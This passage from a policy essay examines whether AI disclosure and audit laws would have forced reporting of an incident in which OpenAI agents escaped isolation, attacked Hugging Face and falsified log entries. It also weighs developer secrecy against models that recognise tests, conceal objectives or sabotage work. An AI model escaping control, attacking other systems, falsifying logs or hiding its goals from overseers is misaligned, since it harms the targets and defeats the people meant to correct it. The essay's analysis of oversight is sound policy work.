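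OpenAI could still reply that the falsified entries were small tests, and that the outside investigators found very little reasoning about how to deceive people. That would probably be enough to show that the incident did not demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues are therefore probably right about the result, though the law is less clear than they imply. It is strange that the answer depends on a few false log entries, even though hundreds of agents had broken into another company.

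The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have given a clearer answer. It uses nearly the same list but doesn't require injury for stolen weights or loss of control. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the act's four triggers require no harm. Agents that escape their isolation and attack another company have surely escaped their developer's control. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July, so it would have had until 23 July to report.

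OpenAI announced its role publicly on 21 July, so this deadline alone would have gained nothing. An earlier deadline might have helped, because one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reaching the internet around 26 May. If that counted as loss of control, a regulator would have heard about it six weeks before the attack. But the bill does not define loss of control, and OpenAI could have called the May episode a badly configured test environment. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar objection to a proposed federal framework, noting that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still has no settled definition of a reportable incident.

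The bill would have helped more after the report, when the Commerce Department could have ordered a special assessment and the assessor would have had a legal right to the staff and training records that the voluntary inquiry left out.

European law applied in July, but the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone. Under the Code of Practice, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI would therefore have had to file a report by 25 July, at least about GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. It is less clear whether this duty covered the research model behind most of the agents, because the AI Act mainly governs models on the European market and OpenAI had not released this one. Reports under the Code go to the AI Office in confidence.

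| Rule | Position in July 2026 | Would it have compelled disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, but without fines until August | Probably, to the AI Office and in confidence |
| SB 53 | In force | Probably not |
| RAISE Act | Not in force until January 2027 | No |
| SB 315 | Audits not due until 2028 | Not through an audit |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Still a bill | Probably, if it had been law |
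| White House accord | Not yet signed | No, and it is voluntary |

If the Act covers the research model, the Commission has been able since August to ask for much more access than the three investigators got. It could require OpenAI to reactivate the model under secure conditions and let experts rerun the moments when agents decided to join the attack.

### Demanding an answer that nobody has

Regulators cannot use these powers to obtain an explanation that does not exist. If the Commission asked OpenAI how its network turned an impossible task into a decision to attack Hugging Face, "we don't know" might be a complete and truthful answer. Punishing that answer would make things worse, because a company could avoid the penalty by inventing a confident explanation that no regulator could refute. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from knowingly making false statements in their published reports,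 but excuses false statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. It would therefore not punish a developer for a sincere but mistaken theory of how a model works, which is probably right while the science is so young.

A mandate can at least require the developer and its auditors to state what they don't know. The bill does this for the licensed organisations, which must list anything that kept them from a thorough assessment. But it also asks them for a judgement that mechanistic opacity may put out of reach. They have to assess whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In the simplest case, with *B* the expected benefit, *C* the cost of a catastrophe and *p* its probability, a model passes if

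*p* < *B* / *C*

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit is $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. The model then passes if *p* is below 1 per cent. An auditor whose evidence only places *p* between 0.1 and 5 per cent can't tell whether the model passes. Inspecting the safeguards would narrow the range somewhat. The remaining uncertainty is partly about what the model would do in circumstances unlike any test, and for now there is often no way to find that out.

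The licensing rules make this problem worse. The Commerce Department can license an organisation only after finding that every part of the applicant's plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses meet this standard. No applicant could honestly promise that today. An official who read the standard strictly would therefore license nobody, and very large developers would escape the assessments, because their duty to hire an assessor begins only after the first licence is issued. Congress would do better to require the best available methods and a plain statement of their limits.

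Other duties don't depend on anyone understanding the network. A duty to test can uncover facts that no one knew. For example, a regulator could require a developer to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, repeat its safety evaluations and report both sets of results. The law should let regulators choose the technique and change it quickly, since the methods of 2026 may look crude by 2028.

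A duty to keep records would matter more as interpretability tools improve. Investigators might one day explain an incident that nobody can explain now, if someone has kept the weights, transcripts and training records. The July bill mainly requires developers to keep audit reports and their supporting material, usually for five years. It should also cover the raw evidence of serious incidents. Storing the weights costs little, although each extra copy adds a risk of theft.

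The strongest duty is to withhold a model until someone has resolved the doubts about it. The EU rules and the American bill both give a government some power to stop a model, but the government must first show a problem. The European Commission can keep a model off the market as an interim measure if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and, on first examination, a breach of the Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's release, development or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. The Secretary would need to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Developers therefore benefit when nobody can detect a model's dangers, because the government cannot then demonstrate them.

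Reversing the burden of proof completely would be too harsh, because no developer can prove that its model would never deceive anyone. Requiring such proof would ban every frontier model, including safe ones. A better rule would base a model's permitted uses on the evidence about it. A developer that cannot show how an agent behaves without supervision could still sell it for work that people check. The July bill would allow such a limit, since it lets the Secretary restrict particular uses instead of the whole model, but again only in an emergency.

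### Cost, leaks and hollow compliance

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, has argued that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for working out what an audit of a frontier developer would cost. If one of the very large companies paid for 20 auditors at $500,000 each per year, the bill would be $10 million, or at most about 0.3 per cent of its yearly spending on AI, which is at least $3.3 billion. The time of the company's own engineers might cost more, but even several times that sum would not be a serious burden. Cost is a much better objection to rules that cover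 small firms, and the FRONTIER Act does not cover them.

Leaks are a more serious worry, because a thief could steal the weights from an auditor who has them, but auditors who work on the company's own machines don't need a copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises, and using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Restricting access in this way is a good idea, but AI summaries need care, since GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries of the Hugging Face transcripts missed important things and made others seem excusable.

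The hardest objection to answer is that companies and auditors will complete the required steps without serious scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself warns that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act is especially vulnerable to this because it checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, and a vague framework is easy to follow. Federal minimum standards for those frameworks would help if they are specific enough.

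The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. The bill forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still go easy on a client it hopes to keep. A licensed organisation could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, but it would be liable in court only for proven wilful misconduct, not for carelessness. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. The FRONTIER Act also has a simpler safeguard, which is that the Commerce Department can order a new assessment to check an earlier one. The department should do this at random and use a different organisation, so that every auditor knows a competitor may repeat its work.

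## Does a developer's ignorance of its own model make its secrecy harmless?

An access mandate is worth its cost only if developers have something that an overseer needs. One could argue that they don't:

- To judge a model's risk, an overseer needs to know why the model behaves as it does.
- The developer doesn't know why either.
- A company can't withhold what it doesn't know, so its secrecy costs oversight nothing.

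One objection is that an overseer also needs other facts, such as test results and incident records. A defender of the argument could answer that these are of little use without an explanation of the model's behaviour. Good test results may be no evidence of how the model behaves in real use if it can recognise tests. Training records show what the company rewarded, but not what the network learned. On this view, nobody can interpret the evidence in a developer's files, so an overseer who obtained them would be as ignorant as the developer.

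### What developers admit they don't know

Developers do say that they are ignorant of their own models. Amodei said so in 2025, and Anthropic repeated it in October 2026 in the prospectus for its initial public offering, where American law requires a company to describe its risks. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), the company told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well the models' aims match its own "may decline as a result". KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) quotes its warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Anthropic also expects that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that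 are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that the company cannot guarantee it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict.

A prospectus is imperfect evidence. Warning investors about a risk helps protect a company from lawsuits if the risk materialises, so the company's lawyers have a reason to list every risk they can think of. But Anthropic was also trying to sell shares, which gave it a reason not to exaggerate, and its researchers' doubts about test recognition support the warnings.

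These admissions are about what the models might do and whether Anthropic's tests would catch it. They don't show that developers are ignorant of everything that causes a model's behaviour. OpenAI and xAI traced their chatbots' failures in 2025 to particular changes without understanding the networks. Developers can't give a full mechanistic account, but they often know, or could find out, which of their own decisions caused a problem.

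### What developers do know

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully understanding how it works. They rely on records of what happened to patients who took it. A manufacturer that hid bad trial results could not excuse itself by saying that it didn't fully understand how the drug works either.

The comparison with drug trials is imperfect, because a model might recognise a test and behave better during it, which a patient's body can't do. But this mostly makes good results less trustworthy. If a company's tests caught a model sabotaging its work, an overseer would want to know, even if nobody could explain why the model did it.

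Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies have substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities and limits, the adequacy of their safeguards, and the risk of different kinds of harm. They said that companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

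The letter gives no examples, so its credibility depends on the signatories' experience, and six of them were anonymous. Neel Nanda, who signed by name, later argued that interpretability will not reliably find deception. His two positions are compatible, since a company can know important facts about its model without being able to explain how it works.

A good example is how far a model's training data overlaps with the tests that people use to judge it. Let *q* be the share of test questions that were in the training data, and *a* the model's accuracy on questions it has never seen. If the model has memorised every question it saw, its score is

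*s* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*a*

If half the questions on a test were in a model's training data and it gets all of those right, a score of 80 per cent means it got only 60 per cent of the new ones right. This overlap makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, and may make it look safer than it is on a test of honesty. A developer can estimate the overlap by searching its training data for the questions, without understanding the network. Outsiders who don't have the data can only guess.

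Developers also make measurements that nobody else can. OpenAI recently published how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time and proposed it as a way to follow AI progress, according to thezvi, in *AI #197*. A base model is the text predictor that a company has before post-training. Perplexity measures how well it predicts a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

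perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. An overseer can treat falling perplexity as a warning that more capable models are on the way. OpenAI can calculate perplexity without knowing how the network makes its predictions, but outsiders usually can't, because the company doesn't release its base models.

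Other facts concern the company more than the model. Staff know which incidents they have seen, as OpenAI's staff did when agents reached the internet in May 2026. They also know which safeguards are switched on, how much work they give to unreleased models, and what they plan to let those models do next. Anthropic told investors that its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research. An overseer would want to know how large that share is and who checks the results.

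### How much they publish

Two indexes give a rough idea of how much of this reaches the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores thirteen developers of large general-purpose models out of 100.

Each of the 100 indicators records whether a company discloses a particular fact, such as where it got its training data or how much computing power it used. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Seven companies in the middle, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36.

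Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. In its notes on Claude 4 in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the index team writes that Anthropic's privacy documentation does not specify the sources of the data.

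The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two years aren't directly comparable. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers changed the indicators, made several harder to satisfy, and added four companies. Some of the decline is probably real. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute, which it had published the year before. Scores also reflect companies' effort, because those that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Anthropic did not prepare one, so the researchers collected its information themselves.

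IBM's score is hard to reconcile with the view that developers disclose little because they don't understand their own models. IBM discloses far more than Anthropic, though there is no reason to think it understands its networks much better. It sells mainly to businesses and has less of a technical lead to protect, which probably explains more of the difference than understanding does.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more broadly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts chose how to weight the indicators. The institute converted their grades to a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), averaged them for each area, and then averaged the area scores.

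| Company | Overall score | Grade for information sharing | Group in the 2025 transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | Middle |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B− | Middle |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B− | Middle (as Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Middle |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | Middle (as Alibaba) |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Bottom |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | Middle |
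| Mistral | 0.33 | D− | Bottom |

Half of the ten indicators behind Anthropic's B+ for information sharing concern whether a company signed a pledge, endorsed a statement or filled in a questionnaire, so the grade does not mean that Anthropic publishes most of what it knows. The institute also admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It has trouble distinguishing poor safety practices from undisclosed ones, so some of the low grades may partly reflect a lack of disclosure.

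The index contains one good example of a fact that only a company could supply. OpenAI disclosed in the survey that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". An overseer can readily see the problem, since any danger to the company's own systems would have begun before the outside testers finished. No other company disclosed how its outside testing relates to internal use.

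### Why ignorance can make secrecy worse

A developer that doesn't know something may still have the materials from which others could find it out. In the auditing game, the teams with the training data found a hidden objective that the team without it missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's own staff have a 40 per cent chance of finding a serious fault, and that three outside teams each have a 20 per cent chance. If the teams' chances are independent, the probability that everyone misses the fault falls from 60 per cent to

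0.6 × 0.8³ ≈ 31 per cent

The real benefit would be smaller because the teams would use similar tools and miss similar things. But outsiders don't share the developer's deadlines or its assumptions about where to look. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company has a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, so much of this benefit is still available. Outside review is more valuable for Anthropic because it relies on its own models for safety research and has warned investors that misaligned models could undermine that work.

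An overseer also needs to know how ignorant the developer is. Suppose a company audits a model for hidden objectives and reports that it found nothing. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that the model has one, and *d* the probability that the audit would detect it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that the model has a hidden objective after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

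If the probability *p* that a model has a hidden objective is 20 per cent before an audit, and the audit detects nine hidden objectives in ten, a clean result lowers the probability to about 2 per cent. If the audit detects only three in ten, the probability is still about 15 per cent. The company could truthfully report "we found nothing" in either case. It can estimate the detection rate *d* by planting objectives in copies of its model and counting how many its auditors find. The estimate will probably be too high, because planted objectives tend to be easier to find than real ones, but it is much better than no estimate. When Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure alignment may decline, such an estimate would have shown them how good that ability was at the time.

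Secrecy also makes it easier for a company to exaggerate either its understanding of a model or its ignorance. Anthropic's summary of the auditing game was more confident than the research paper about what the features did, and readers could notice this only because Anthropic published both. After an accident, a company might claim that nobody could have foreseen the model's behaviour, and only the company's internal messages and test results could prove otherwise.

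If ignorance excused secrecy, a company would have a reason not to test its models, since it could avoid awkward disclosures that way. A duty to disclose test results creates the same incentive unless the law also requires testing.

### Questions that disclosure would not answer

A developer's secrecy does no harm where it concerns facts that nobody can currently discover, such as how a network's activations produced a particular decision, or how the network would behave in circumstances unlike any test. Outsiders can't establish these facts even for OLMo 3, although Ai2 has published almost everything about it. A regulator with few staff should not spend months demanding more documents in the hope of finding an explanation that nobody has written.

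More documentation can even do harm if people mistake it for evidence of safety. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, shows that Anthropic's section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, so length is a poor guide to danger. A reader could finish Anthropic's section in about five hours and learn many things that could go wrong without necessarily learning which are likely.

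A large disclosure should not in itself reassure an overseer. If the documents could not have revealed a hidden objective, then *d* in the formula for a clean audit is zero, and reading all of them without finding one leaves the probability of a hidden objective at 20 per cent. The overseer may still feel safer after so much work. Some of the experts behind the AI Safety Index raised related concerns that new legal duties could become box-ticking exercises and that companies use safety claims to market products that differ little on the largest risks.

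An overseer can reduce this danger by starting from a decision it has to make, such as whether to let a model run without supervision, and asking only for records that could change that decision. It would receive fewer documents but know why it needed each one. It should also ask the developer which risks those records could not have revealed.

### Misuse, theft and rivals

A better defence of secrecy than developers' ignorance is that some of what they know is dangerous or valuable. Criminals who obtained a model's weights could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. A detailed report on how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could teach others to do the same. Rivals could copy a training method that was expensive to develop, and an unusually careful company might then lose its lead to a careless one.

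These are real dangers. CBS News reports that Anthropic warned investors about theft by states, hackers and its own staff, including people who might take a job there under a false identity. The commercial worry is also legitimate, but it has limits. Nolan notes that the same prospectus sets out Anthropic's losses, revenue and infrastructure plans, all of which interest competitors. Securities law gives investors a right to information that a company would rather keep secret, and it is hard to see why people exposed to a model's risks should have a weaker claim.

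This defence is also hard to reconcile with the argument from ignorance, though the two don't strictly contradict each other, because a training method can be valuable to rivals even if nobody understands the network it produces. The records that would help a rival most, on data, rewards and failed experiments, are often the ones an investigator would examine to find the cause of a failure. A company that says these records are too valuable to show anyone therefore can't plausibly claim that they would be useless to an overseer.

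Confidential access on the company's own machines removes much of the danger. Suppose that 2,000 employees already have access to a secret, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking it in a year. With *k* people, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᵏ

which is about 1.98 per cent for the employees alone. Six outsiders who were each ten times as likely to leak would raise it to about 2.04 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a few outsiders add little risk when thousands of insiders already have the same access.

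The calculation leaves out the extra damage a theft would do if the evaluator works with several developers. People also remember what they have read and may later work for a competitor. Contracts can forbid them to use that knowledge, but a breach would be hard to prove.

A developer may also distrust the government that receives its secrets. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, and the Department of War labelled the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Whoever is right, a company in such a dispute could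 reasonably fear that officials would use its confidential records to punish it. A law could reduce that fear by giving independent auditors, rather than officials, access to the records, limiting what officials may do with the findings, and letting the company appeal quickly to a court.

Confidential access still leaves other experts unable to check a verdict, as Cotra warned. But some of the evidence behind the verdict would be of little use to a thief or a rival: the overlap between training data and tests, the number of serious incidents, the date when staff began using a model, and the share of planted faults that the company's auditors found. Developers could publish this information while keeping their weights and training methods confidential.
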